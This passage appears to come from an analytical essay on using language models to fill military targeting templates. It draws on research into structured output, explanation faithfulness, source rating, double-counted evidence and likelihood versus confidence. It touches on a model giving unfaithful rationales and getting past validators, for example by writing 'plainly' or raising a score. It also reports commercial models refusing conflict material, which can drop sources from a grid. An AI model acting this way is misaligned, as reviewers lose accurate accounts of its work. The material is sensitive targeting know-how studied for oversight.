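Chavan tested to what extent outputs in the correct form also have correct content. He gave 14 tasks to five small models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The share of valid outputs ranged from 78.6% to 100% across the models without constraints, and was 100% for all five with constrained decoding. Constrained decoding also corrected some content. Two models had entered prices on a receipt as text, such as "$4.98", and gave the right numbers when the schema required numbers.

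Other errors survived the constraints. One task required two function calls, a web search and an email. The smallest model made only the search call, with or without constraints, and the schema accepted this because it required at least one call. Another model made both calls under XGrammar and got full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Chavan calls this a "hollow rescue". A gaps field containing only an empty numbered list could pass validation in the same way.

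A tighter schema would catch the missing call but not the empty email. Targeting software can count the sources it gives the model, so for Building A it could require exactly three rows, one for each source. But it can't ensure that the rows contain anything useful, and a minimum length would only encourage the model to pad them or, worse, make things up.

### Asking, masking and converting

Constrained decoding is one of three common ways to get a model's output into a template. Developers can also describe the format in the prompt, or let the model answer in free text and use a second call to convert the answer.

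Prompting works with any model but doesn't guarantee that the output will fit the template. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) reports that models returned valid JSON 65% of the time when asked for it, compared with 96% under constrained decoding. Constrained decoding can still leave a form unfinished if the output reaches its length limit.

Converting a free-text answer afterwards lets the model work without following a format. The main drawback is a second call, which Nguyen and colleagues estimate nearly doubles the number of tokens. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that most models kept nearly the same accuracy after converting their answers, but Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, sometimes introduced errors.

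A further risk of conversion in targeting is that the table will repeat the draft's omissions and exaggerations in a tidier form, as it would with the fluent paragraph about Building A. The second call should therefore receive the original sources along with the draft, and fill the table from the sources.

Newer methods try to combine free reasoning with a guaranteed form. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) let a model reason freely until it produces a special trigger token, after which the software starts masking, all within one call. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) describes a two-stage version, in which the model writes a free draft and then uses it to fill the form. The average probability of the tokens in the form rose from 0.393 to 0.527, which means the model produced the form more easily but doesn't show that its contents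 were correct.

### The dispute over lost accuracy

These methods exist because researchers suspected that requiring a format makes models reason worse. Tam and colleagues started the dispute in 2024 by comparing ordinary text, formats requested in the prompt, and "JSON mode", a provider setting that ensures valid JSON. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76% in ordinary text and 75% when the prompt asked for JSON without specifying the fields. The score fell to 49% when the prompt also specified the fields. Almost all the model's JSON was readable, so broken formatting can't explain the drop.

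In a less-cited result from the same paper, JSON mode often did as well as free text or better on classification tasks, where the model picks from a list. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, was markedly better in JSON mode at choosing one of 49 medical diagnoses. Deciding what a building is used for is a similar task if the staff supplies a list of possible uses, though the model must also weigh conflicting reports.

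Will Kurt replied on the blog of dottxt, a company that makes structured-output software, and blamed the losses on poor prompts and badly designed schemas. Geng and colleagues used his prompts with Llama 3.1 8B and found that constraints raised the GSM8K score from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the tool. All their schemas gave the model a reasoning field before the answer.

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explains why that field matters. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token. If a grammar permits only "yes" or "no", the model has to reach its answer in a single step. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, it then can't solve some problems that it could solve by writing out intermediate steps. Banerjee and colleagues proved that adding room for reasoning before the answer restores this ability. Their method, which alternates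 between free and constrained text, raised scores by up to 10 percentage points on tests of symbolic mathematics and logic.

In 2026, Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of masking. The six open-weight models they tested, which anyone can download and run, averaged 61.5% on mathematics, science and logic when answering in free text. Asking for a format lowered the average to 57.3%, and adding the mask lowered it further to 55.7%, so most of the loss came from the request. Tam and colleagues' result for GPT-3.5 Turbo is consistent with this, since it involved no mask.

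Three of the four commercial models that Lee and colleagues tested scored no lower on average when asked to answer in a set format. One of them was Grok 4.1 Fast, from xAI, a reported Pentagon supplier. Nemotron 3 Nano, a small model from Nvidia, another reported supplier, did less well. When asked for JSON, it lost 14 points on graduate-level science questions, though it gained 8 on logic puzzles. Maven may run other versions of these models, but the differences are a reason to test the model it uses with the template it will fill.

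In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) tested a longer form, closer in size to a targeting template. He asked the model to give, in JSON, its understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the final answer. As a control, he asked for the same content in prose. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 100 hard mathematics problems, averaged over three runs.

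| Model | Brief reasoning prompt | Same content in prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Lee and colleagues, by contrast, found that Haiku lost no accuracy in JSON on another set of competition problems, probably because their form was shorter. It had two fields, while Fan's was so long that Haiku often ran out of its token allowance, which Fan considers the main cause of its drop. GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points with four times the allowance, so truncation doesn't explain every case. Fan concludes that a format reduces accuracy when the task is already hard for the model. Even Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, though the difference was only seven answers out of 133.

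Masking can sharply reduce a very small model's accuracy. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen turn requests into calendar entries. Every output was valid with or without masking, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% without the mask to 48% with it. Almost all the errors were wrong durations. In one, a 30-minute meeting was entered as 180 minutes, which a calendar would still accept.

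Nguyen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in October 2026. With the prompt and expected format held constant, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding across eleven open models, and limits on the answer's content, such as "exactly four letters", helped most. An example from Geng and colleagues suggests how both results could be right. If a model is about to write "89,000" and the schema forbids the comma, it may get the zeros wrong and write "890000" instead. A user who could have read "89,000" has then lost a correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues' proof can't rule out such losses, because in it they count "89,000" as wrong for breaking the format. This may not be what happened to Ray's calendar entries.

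Letting the model reason before it fills in the template recovers much of the lost accuracy. When Fan had Haiku solve each problem freely and then fill in the JSON, Haiku's score rose from 54% to 82%, compared with 89% when it had no form to fill in. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a separate formatting call significantly improved results for 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened two. A hidden reasoning stage before the answer improved 43 but worsened 11.

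For a targeting template, this evidence favours using a capable model, letting it reason freely before it fills in the form, and setting short fields and a generous length limit. The evidence comes almost entirely from problems with one correct answer, such as sums and logic puzzles. Assessing a building from three ambiguous sources is a different kind of problem, and it is not known how much, if at all, the template worsens the model's answers there.

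### Which field comes first

Each token a model writes depends only on the tokens before it, so a rationale can influence the likelihood only if it is written first. Once the likelihood is written, the model can only fit the rationale to it.

Tam and colleagues found a clear case of this on a task that asks for the last letter of each word in a list. GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse in JSON mode than when the prompt alone requested JSON. Every JSON-mode response put the answer before the reason, so the model was guessing the answer and then explaining it.

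The military habit of stating the bottom line first could cause the same problem if a staff writes it into the model's instructions. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) attributes a drop in a reasoning method's performance to instructions of this kind, which ask for the conclusion first. The method had worked well without them.

Commercial guidance doesn't always put the evidence before the label either. For classifications that people will review, dottxt recommends a schema with a label, evidence, a summary and a confidence score, in that order. The company says these short fields keep the accuracy benefits of reasoning. But the model fills in the label first, so reasoning can improve the label only if the model has already done it somewhere else. The company also suggests approving high-confidence outputs automatically, which would be reckless in targeting.

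A model can write the fields in a different order from the one in which a reviewer reads them. For Building A, the model could fill in the evidence grid and list the gaps, then write the rationale, then give the likelihood and confidence, and state the judgement last. Software could then move the judgement to the top of the page. The grid should come before the rationale because the rationale could affect the likelihood, correcting it if careful or pushing it up if one-sided. Designers should also check the order of the fields in the raw output, since a setting that guarantees valid JSON may not guarantee that order.

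### Whether the rationale explains the answer

If the model writes the rationale before the score, the rationale can affect the score, but it may not. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it describes what produced the answer. The sentence "One person reports seeing ammunition crates inside" may accurately describe the report but still be unfaithful if the model's score of 75% came from something else, such as the word "military" in an old database entry.

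When GPT-3.5 Turbo gave its answer before its reason, the text under "reason" looked like reasoning but could not have influenced the answer. This is the plainest evidence that a model's stated reasons can be unfaithful.

Many current models produce a long hidden trace of reasoning before any visible output, so most of the work is done before they fill in any field of the template, whatever the order of the fields. Lee and colleagues found signs that models use the trace mostly to work out the answer, not to format it. The length of the trace depended mainly on how hard the question was, and hardly on whether the answer had to be in a special format. At most 3% of the sentences in the traces mentioned the format. The printed rationale is therefore a second, shorter account, and it may leave out whatever decided the recommendation. Showing the reviewer the full trace would not solve this problem,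 because the trace would be long and might itself be incomplete.

Few of the format experiments examined explanations. Ray's software could check whether the intermediate steps a model wrote were correct, but even a correct step may have had no effect on the answer. These studies therefore can't show how often a rationale written before a score determines that score.

A staff could test this on its own system by changing the input. For Building A, it could remove the human-source report and run the model again. The rationale presents that report as the main support, so the likelihood should fall well below 75%. If it barely changes, something else produced the number. The staff could also keep the sources, replace the rationale with one that stresses the ordinary-warehouse explanation, and have the model continue from there. If the likelihood stayed the same, that would suggest the rationale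 doesn't affect it. These tests take several runs per case, so they are easier to do before a system enters service than during a busy day of operations.

### Checks across fields

Individually valid fields can contradict one another. The model may write in the prose that Building A is "clearly" an ammunition store but enter "low" in the confidence field, and a reviewer who reads only the prose will see only the stronger claim.

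JSON Schema can use if-then conditions to express some rules that link fields, such as requiring at least one gap whenever confidence is low. Support for these conditions varies between tools, so it is safer to put the rules in a separate program that runs on the finished output. Thoughtworks recommends software libraries that validate an output and automatically prompt the model again if the output fails.

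For Building A, the program could reject "clearly", "confirms" or "solid basis" in a rationale with low confidence, and "very likely" beside 75% if the staff reserves that phrase for higher probabilities. It could require a matching row in the grid if the rationale mentions "online reporting", and reject "corroborates" if the grid contains a warning that two sources may share an origin.

Word lists are crude. A simple filter would reject "The image clearly shows covered trucks" even if the photograph is sharp and the description is fair. A model could also get past the filter by writing "plainly" or by leaving out the warehouse. A second language model could judge whether the tone fits the rating, but it could also be wrong.

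Software could instead mask the forbidden words while the model writes, and Nguyen and colleagues ran a small preliminary experiment on filtering prohibited content this way. But to ban "clearly" only when confidence is low, the software needs the confidence rating before the model writes the rationale, and the rationale has to come first if it is to shape the rating. Checking the fields after the model has written both avoids this conflict.

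If a model is asked to retry because "clearly" in its prose does not fit a confidence score of "low", it can delete the word or raise the score to "high", and a validator would accept either change. The software should therefore lock the scores and let the model rewrite only the prose. Retries also do not help when the fields agree with each other but are all wrong. Ray similarly notes that a second attempt often repairs malformed JSON but does not correct wrong answers in valid JSON.

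If the rewritten prose still fails after two or three attempts, the software should show the reviewer both the sentence and the rating, marked as a conflict. When a model keeps writing "clearly" next to a "low" rating, either the wording or the rating may be wrong, and the reviewer can check the sources to find out which.

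## The evidence grid: rating and linking sources

To check a sentence in the rationale, a reviewer has to find its source. The four-column grid for Building A showed that the case was weak, but a reviewer could not have used it to find the line where the witness mentions crates, or to work out how much the online post adds to the case.

### What each row should hold

A fuller grid needs eight entries for each source. The table below shows them for Building A, with one source per column.

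| Entry | Overhead image | Human-source report | Online post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Satellite image of the site | One informant with no earlier reports on file | Account with no known owner |
| Date | Taken four days ago | Filed nine days ago, date of the visit not given | Posted seven days ago |
| Exact claim | Covered trucks are at the loading doors | Ammunition crates are inside | The building is an ammunition store |
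| Supporting passage | Marked area at the north doors | "There were ammunition crates along the back wall" | "That place is an ammo store" |
| Source reliability | B | F | F |
| Information credibility | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Direction | Supports | Supports | Supports |
| Dependence | None known | None known | May repeat the informant's account |

The date should be the date of the observation, which can be much earlier than the date of the document. The informant filed the report nine days ago but may have visited the building last year. A database entry can be dated yesterday because someone copied it then, but be based on a ten-year-old image.

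The claim and the source passage need separate entries because the model writes the claim in its own words. A reader who sees both can tell whether the model has stretched "crates along the back wall" into "large stocks of munitions". Software can catch invented quotations by checking that the quoted words occur in the document, but this check does not catch stretched claims.

The direction entry needs a third permitted value, "neither", or the mask will push the model to label irrelevant evidence as for or against the judgement. Even a reliable source can easily supply irrelevant evidence. The image's B2 rating means that the trucks are probably there, but it doesn't indicate what they were carrying.

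### The Admiralty code

The letters and numbers come from the Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO still uses. The letter rates the source and the number rates the information.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
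| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

Reliability depends mostly on how often the source has been right before. Credibility is how likely a single item is to be true, given everything else the analyst knows. Analysts are supposed to judge the two independently. For example, an improbable report from a usually reliable source is rated B5, and a report from an unreliable source that others confirm is rated E1.

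The code fits into a schema as two fields with six permitted values each. *Admiralty Scale*, a page in a software repository, already provides it as machine-readable tags. But F and 6 mean "unknown", and software that sorts rows from best to worst could easily put them below E and 5. The informant at Building A, for example, has no track record and so should be left out of the ranking.

More seriously, the number can count against a report that corrects stale intelligence. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) quote an older NATO standard that gave a 5 to information that "positively contradicts previously reported information". Under that wording, the first report that a barracks had become a school could have received a 5, or "improbable", because the database still listed a barracks. A model that follows the definition literally would mark down the row a reviewer most needs to see. The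 template should therefore instruct the model to compare dates before marking down a new report for contradicting older ones.

### How analysts use the two scales

Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, tested the code on 37 US Army captains who were finishing an intelligence course. At the time, the Army called the second scale "accuracy", but it had the same 1 to 6 ratings.

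Samet gave the captains a source's reliability letter and asked how likely the report was to carry each accuracy number. If the scales are independent, the letter should make no difference, and ten captains answered that way. The other 27 expected the ratings to match, A with 1, B with 2 and so on. They also treated F, which means that a source's reliability can't be judged, as the bottom of the scale, and thought a report from an F source more than twice as likely to be rated "improbable" as "confirmed". When Samet asked directly, 24 of the 37 said they couldn't truly make the two judgements independently.

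They had good reason to expect the two ratings to match. Samet cites data from an Army field exercise in which fewer than half the reports carried both ratings. Among those that did, 87% had matching ratings and 74% were rated B2, so the ratings did little to distinguish one report from another. In a follow-up study, officers on an intelligence course differed from the school's answer about 15% of the time for reliability and 49% for credibility. A flow chart of simple questions did not improve their ratings.

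Some of the overlap is sensible. As Samet points out, if an analyst has only the source's record to go on, that record is the best available estimate of whether the report is true. Analysts told to keep the scales independent are being told to ignore that estimate. But when an analyst bases the number on the letter without saying so, a later reader can mistake the pair for two separate findings.

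The captains also disagreed about what the words meant. Their estimates of the probability that a "fairly reliable" report was true ranged from 40% to 80%, and their estimates for "possibly true" covered the same range. They largely agreed on the order of the combined ratings, so the code works better for ranking reports than for showing how far to trust them.

When the letter and number conflicted, the captains usually gave more weight to the number. On average, they gave a report rated E1, which came from an unreliable source but was confirmed by others, a 75% chance of being true. They gave 38% to an A5 report, which came from a completely reliable source but seemed improbable. One step on the credibility scale moved their estimates about as much as two steps on the reliability scale.

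Fifty years later, Kelly and colleagues showed combinations of the code to 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts, 62% of whom knew the scales, and to 175 members of the public. Participants rated how accurate, informative and trustworthy such information would be, and how likely they would be to use it. The analysts again thought E1 more likely to be accurate than A5, but their ratings of less extreme pairs did not differ significantly. When rating trustworthiness, the analysts gave more weight to the letter. Two readers can therefore rank the same rows differently if one is judging accuracy and the other trustworthiness.

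An earlier, smaller study found that people were less consistent with themselves when the letter and number pointed in opposite directions. Kelly and colleagues suspected that this result came from the scoring method, which favoured extreme answers. The pattern disappeared from both their data and the older data when they used a different method, and they consider the question open. They showed people only the codes, with no report attached. A real report might help people reconcile a conflicting letter and number, or it might give them more to disagree about.

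Samet wanted to replace both scales with a single probability that the report is true, and 21 of his captains also favoured a single scale. This would discard information useful to a reviewer, because a 60% from a good source with a surprising report calls for a different check than a 60% from an unknown source with a plausible one. It seems better to keep both ratings, print their meanings in words and require a short reason for each, such as "F: no earlier reports on file". Kelly and colleagues mention a list of questions that Irwin and Mandel drew up in 2019 for analysts evaluating information, and a model could answer such questions before it chooses a letter.

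### One witness, counted twice

Samet also asked what "confirmed by other sources" means when a few sources confirm each other by repeating the same improbable item. The online post about Building A raises this problem, and simple arithmetic shows how much the answer matters.

The calculation uses *odds*, the chance that a claim is true set against the chance that it is false. Suppose that among comparable buildings in the area, one in five is an ammunition store. Before anyone looks at the evidence, the odds are 1:4. Each piece of evidence then has a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the judgement is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the judgement is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. If the pieces of evidence are independent, the ratios multiply:

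final odds = starting odds × ratio for the image × ratio for the report × ratio for the post

More exactly, the pieces of evidence must be independent of each other once we know whether the building is a store. Three honest witnesses to the same crates will agree, so the test is whether each could have reported something different.

Take ratios of 4 for the image, 3 for the human report and 3 for the post.

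| Evidence added | Ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1:4 | 20% |
| Image | 4 | 1:1 | 50% |
| Human-source report | 3 | 3:1 | 75% |
| Post, if independent | 3 | 9:1 | 90% |
| Post, if it repeats the report | 1 | 3:1 | 75% |

If the author of the post only repeated the informant's account, the post would be just as likely to appear whether the account was true or false. Once the informant's report has been counted, the post's likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 75%. The template's figure for Building A matches this reading, while the confident prose paragraph was closer to the 90%.

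The staff would be wrong about one such building in ten at 90%, but about one in four at 75%. If five accounts repeated the story and the staff counted each as independent, the odds would reach 729:1, or 99.9%, even though only one person claimed to have seen the crates.

A grid without a dependence column hides this, and the Admiralty code can make the error worse. An analyst who notices that the post agrees with the informant may raise the informant's rating from 3 to 1, "confirmed by other sources". The post then counts twice, once in its own row and once in the informant's.

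Sources can also be partly dependent. The author of the post might have heard the informant's story and then walked past the building and seen something too. If that made the remaining ratio 2, the odds would be 6:1, a probability of about 86%. The informant's report could also add little to the image, if the informant never went inside but only saw covered trucks and assumed the rest.

The ratios are invented, and a real staff would have trouble justifying its own. A ratio of 4 for the image is reasonable, even though the template called it weak support, if "not an ammunition store" covers every other building in the area, including empty ones, since most of those have no covered trucks outside. If the alternative were a busy warehouse, the ratio would be close to 1. How strongly a row supports the judgement depends on the alternative, so the grid needs to specify one.

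### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

The best-known grid for comparing alternatives is the matrix in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a method Richards Heuer developed for intelligence analysts. Each explanation gets a column and each piece of evidence gets a row. The analyst rates how consistent each item is with each explanation, on a five-point scale from highly inconsistent to highly consistent, and sets aside items that fit every explanation equally well. The analyst then adds up only the inconsistent ratings, and the explanation with the least evidence against it ranks first. Heuer intended this to counter *confirmation bias*, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes.

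| Evidence | Ammunition store | Ordinary warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Covered trucks at the loading doors | Consistent | Consistent |
| Informant reports ammunition crates | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Post calls it an ammunition store | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Inconsistent items | 0 | 2 |

For Building A, the matrix includes the alternative that the template lacks, and it shows immediately that the trucks don't help distinguish an ammunition store from a warehouse. But it counts the post as a second piece of evidence against the warehouse, and it has nowhere to record that only one building in five is an ammunition store.

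*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports an experiment in which 50 British intelligence analysts worked on an invented problem with a calculable answer. A captured man belonged to one of four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the local population. The analysts knew how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe, and which of the 12 the man had. The correct calculation, treating the characteristics as independent, gave a 46% chance that he came from the Conda tribe and 31% for the next most likely tribe. Half the analysts, chosen at random, had just taken a half-day course in ACH and had to use it. The others could work as they liked.

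| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Considered how well each item separated the tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% |
| Chose the correct tribe | 36% | 33% |

The third row leaves out nine analysts from the group without ACH whose working was too sparse to judge. Neither group did well, since random guessing would have picked the correct tribe a quarter of the time.

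The researchers had published the same analysts' probability estimates a year earlier. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their sum averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other. The average error in each probability was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without, a gap that could be due to chance. Analysts who used ACH were much better at judging which items were informative, though this did not make their estimates more accurate. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with the items' real value, compared with 0.17 in the other group.

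Simple arithmetic reduced error more. Adjusting each analyst's four numbers to add up to 100% removed 35% of the error, and averaging the adjusted numbers across all 50 analysts brought the reduction to 61%. Software could apply the first correction to a model's output with very little computation whenever the template lists several competing explanations.

These two publications describe one experiment, so counting them as two tests would repeat the mistake with the online post. The analysts were also fairly new, with 14 months' experience on average, and only five of the 25 relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as Heuer intended when he designed ACH. Most added up the evidence on both sides, which Dhami and colleagues think is the better strategy because it discards less. The experiment therefore tested ACH as analysts use it after a short course. In *Test of the analysis of competing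 hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), participants apparently also failed to apply the method properly.

Defenders of ACH could fairly object that real intelligence problems rarely come with exact percentages and that the method was meant for less clear-cut ones. Dhami and colleagues reply that a technique that doesn't help with a well-defined problem is unlikely to help with a poorly defined one. That is plausible, but they did not test it. The problem used in the experiment also had no copied or linked evidence, so the experiment can't show whether a matrix makes people overlook repetition.

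The analysts who used ACH mostly ignored the tribes' shares of the population, probably because the matrix has no row for them. For Building A, a similar mistake, starting from even odds instead of 1:4, would turn the 75% from the image and informant into 92%. The grid should therefore open with a line for the starting odds and their source.

According to Dhami and colleagues, the version of ACH in a British defence handbook has analysts ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. A model could estimate this probability twice for each row, once assuming an ammunition store and once assuming a warehouse. Dividing the first estimate by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and a reviewer can challenge the two estimates more easily than the label "supports weakly".

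### How well models cite and rate sources

All of this assumes that the model reports its sources correctly. *GeopoliticalQA* (Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues, 2026) provides recent figures on material close to intelligence work. It uses 415 public reports from think tanks, governments and other institutions on conflicts, sanctions, cyber threats and similar subjects. A relatively small open-weight model from Google's Gemma family wrote 5,525 questions about the reports and answered each one using at most eight retrieved passages. It had to cite the passages it used and indicate when they were inadequate.

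A second model, GPT-5.4, then graded the answers. It rated 69% as fully faithful to the passages, 23% as acceptable but flawed, and 8% as broken. Faithfulness had the lowest share of top marks among the five specific qualities graded, well below clarity's 97%. Readers would usually find the answers easy to follow, even when the passages didn't fully support them.

The percentages are approximate. GPT-5.4 agreed with human analysts about as well as most of them agreed with each other, but three analysts gave identical faithfulness scores for only 58% of the items they all graded. The researchers were also checking the quality of a dataset, so the 8% is a poor guide to what a leading model would do. But published reports are easier to work with than an informant's statement, which may be vague or deliberately false.

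Finding the right passage was harder than finding the right document. All 15 search systems that Solopova and colleagues tested placed a passage from the correct report among their first ten results at least 93% of the time. For finding the specific passages that the answer cited, the best systems scored about 0.79 on a measure where 1 is a perfect ranking. In an evidence grid, a link to the right 60-page report would look like good sourcing, but the reviewer would still have to search the report for the supporting sentence.

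Six open-weight models also struggled to answer even when the researchers gave them the right passages, particularly on questions about inferences and risks. Deciding what a building is used for is such an inference, so a model could quote the informant correctly and still get the row's direction wrong.

The researchers ran Gemma on their own hardware because commercial services often refused to process material about conflicts and humanitarian crises. In targeting, such a refusal could remove a source from the grid without a visible sign, though counting the rows would reveal it.

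Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed 74 studies of how AI systems collect and analyse public information. More than 20 of the studies named invented content as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system produced it. The rate was 4%, under conditions that Palmieri and colleagues call favourable and impossible to reproduce. They found much more work on collecting and analysing information than on verifying it. No study of systems that choose their own tools tested them against an adversary trying to mislead them. Such an adversary could make Building A look like an ammunition store by writing a few posts.

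The review also warns that high test scores may not carry over to analysts' real work. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 91% on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, while human experts averaged 72%. Another benchmark followed analysts' real workflow, from sorting reports to drafting an assessment. No model met a standard analysts would accept for complex descriptions of attackers or for report quality. The models in both tests are probably behind today's best. Palmieri and colleagues conclude that, for now, models should help with collection and sorting while analysts remain responsible for verification.

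Neither the review's single measured rate nor *GeopoliticalQA* covers a model's ability to assign Admiralty ratings. The reliability letter needs particular care because it depends on the source's record, which a model reading one report from an informant can't see unless the staff supplies it. The model could still write "B", since reports are so often rated B2. It is safer to have software copy the letter from the staff's own register of sources and enter F when the register has nothing on the source. The model can propose the credibility number and give its reason, and the staff can test the number by running the same report several times under different source names. If the number rises and falls with the name alone, it adds no information to the letter.

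Software can also help detect dependence between sources. It can flag rows that share wording, an image or a named witness, and compare dates to see which report came first. It will miss a story retold in other words or another language, so the grid should never show "none known" as "independent". If a row's origin remains unknown, the software can calculate the score twice, once treating the row as a copy and once as independent. For Building A, the reviewer would then see 75% if the post is a copy and 90% if it isn't, and would know that tracing one online account could settle which figure to use.

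## Likelihood and confidence as separate fields

A reviewer may treat two 75% likelihoods differently depending on the confidence in each. They might accept one based on months of observation but send Building A's back for more checking.

In 2007 this distinction helped decide whether the United States would bomb al-Kibar, a site in Syria where the government was reportedly building a nuclear reactor. Michael Hayden, then CIA director, later said he had told President George W. Bush that the site was obviously part of a weapons programme, but that he had low confidence in this judgement because he could find no reprocessing plant and no work on a weapon. Bush answered that such an estimate made a pre-emptive strike very hard to justify. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, add that the reactor was years away from producing material for a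 bomb, so there was little risk in waiting. A likelihood reported alone would have been close to 100% and would have hidden the gaps in the evidence that worried Bush.

### Seven bands and one rule

ODNI's Directive 203 divides likelihood into seven bands and gives analysts two sets of terms for them. Analysts must use one set, and a product that mixes the two needs a disclaimer.

| Probability | First set | Second set |
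|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

Building A's 75% is "likely". The prose version called it "very likely", which starts at 80%.

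The directive also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that Building A is likely an ammunition store" breaks this rule, and a hurried reader could easily read it as "very likely an ammunition store". Separate fields keep the two apart, although a model could still combine them in the rationale.

The directive is much vaguer about confidence than about likelihood. ODNI writes that confidence "may be based on" the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on the analyst's understanding of the topic. The directive does not define low, moderate or high confidence.

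### What followed from an undefined scale

A paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, traces the consequences up to April 2019. ODNI (2024) released it under the Freedom of Information Act.

According to the paper, US analysts rarely used explicit confidence levels before 2002. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried giving percentages for likelihood and letters for confidence in the sources, a system close to the two fields proposed here, but dropped the experiment. The mistaken 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons included confidence levels without explaining them. In 2007 the first version of Directive 203 required analysts to state their confidence, but it did not define the levels either.

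Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low confidence levels, but they disagreed about the criteria. All of them put the quality of the sources first. Some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. "Moderate" seems to have become the default. Senior readers complained that the statements confused them, and in 2013 a deputy director of national intelligence told analysts to state likelihood and confidence separately. The 2015 directive made this the rule, but agencies were still rewriting their guidance in December 2018.

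The university's paper lists four options without choosing between them: improve the guidance, rebuild the scale, replace it, or do nothing. A language model given the same three words without criteria has no better basis for choosing one than the analysts had, and "moderate" sounds safest.

### Assessing uncertainty instead of eliminating it

*Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) attributes part of the confusion between likelihood and confidence to how analysts see their job. An analyst who tries to eliminate uncertainty looks for the right answer, so a well-supported answer and a likely one seem the same.

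Their main example is the 2007 US estimate of Iran's nuclear programme, which defines likelihood and confidence separately in its opening pages. But its key judgements use "confidence" 19 times to convey probability, and never give both ratings for the same prediction. When the estimate expressed "moderate confidence" that Iran had not restarted its weapons programme, a reader could not tell whether the chance of a restart was closer to 20% or 60%.

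Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to assess uncertainty instead, by describing the possibilities and how probable each one is. An analyst can then have high confidence in a 50% estimate, such as the chance of heads for a coin that a laboratory has tested for a year. If the 50% rests on little evidence, the next report could change it completely, and a policymaker who can wait has more reason to.

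Common ways of judging analysts discourage them from reporting honest probabilities. Suppose an analyst thinks a dictator has a 60% chance of staying in power for the year. If she is marked right or wrong on a single prediction, she should predict that he will stay, and her expected score is 0.6. If she earns points equal to the probability she gave to whatever happens, an honest 60/40 forecast has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Claiming to be certain that he will stay would raise it to 0.6. A staff that rated a model by how often its top-ranked answer was right would reward the same overstatement.

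### The same 75%, with different support

Suppose a second building, Building B, also started at odds of 1:4 of being an ammunition store and also now has a likelihood of 75%. Its evidence comes from five independent sources of equal strength. Building A's image has a likelihood ratio of 4 and its informant a ratio of 3, which together multiply the odds by 12. Building B's five ratios must also multiply to 12, so each is the fifth root of 12, or about 1.64.

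Removing a source means dividing the odds by its ratio:

odds without the source = current odds ÷ ratio of the source

| | Building A | Building B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 1:4 (20%) | 1:4 (20%) |
| Likelihood ratios | 4 and 3 | Five of about 1.64 |
| Odds with all the evidence | 3:1 (75%) | 3:1 (75%) |
| Odds after losing one source | 1:1 (50%), without the informant | 1.83:1 (65%) |
| Odds after losing two sources | 1:4 (20%) | 1.11:1 (53%) |

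If the staff discredits the informant, Building A drops from "likely" to "roughly even chance". Building B can lose any one of its sources and remain "likely". It would have to lose two to drop about as far.

Confidence can therefore be defined by how little the likelihood falls when a source fails. Software can calculate this by removing each source in turn, but it must also remove everything else that came from the same origin. If it deletes only the informant's row, it may start counting the online post, which is a copy, as independent evidence with a ratio of 3. The likelihood would then stay at 75%, and the judgement would look more robust than it is.

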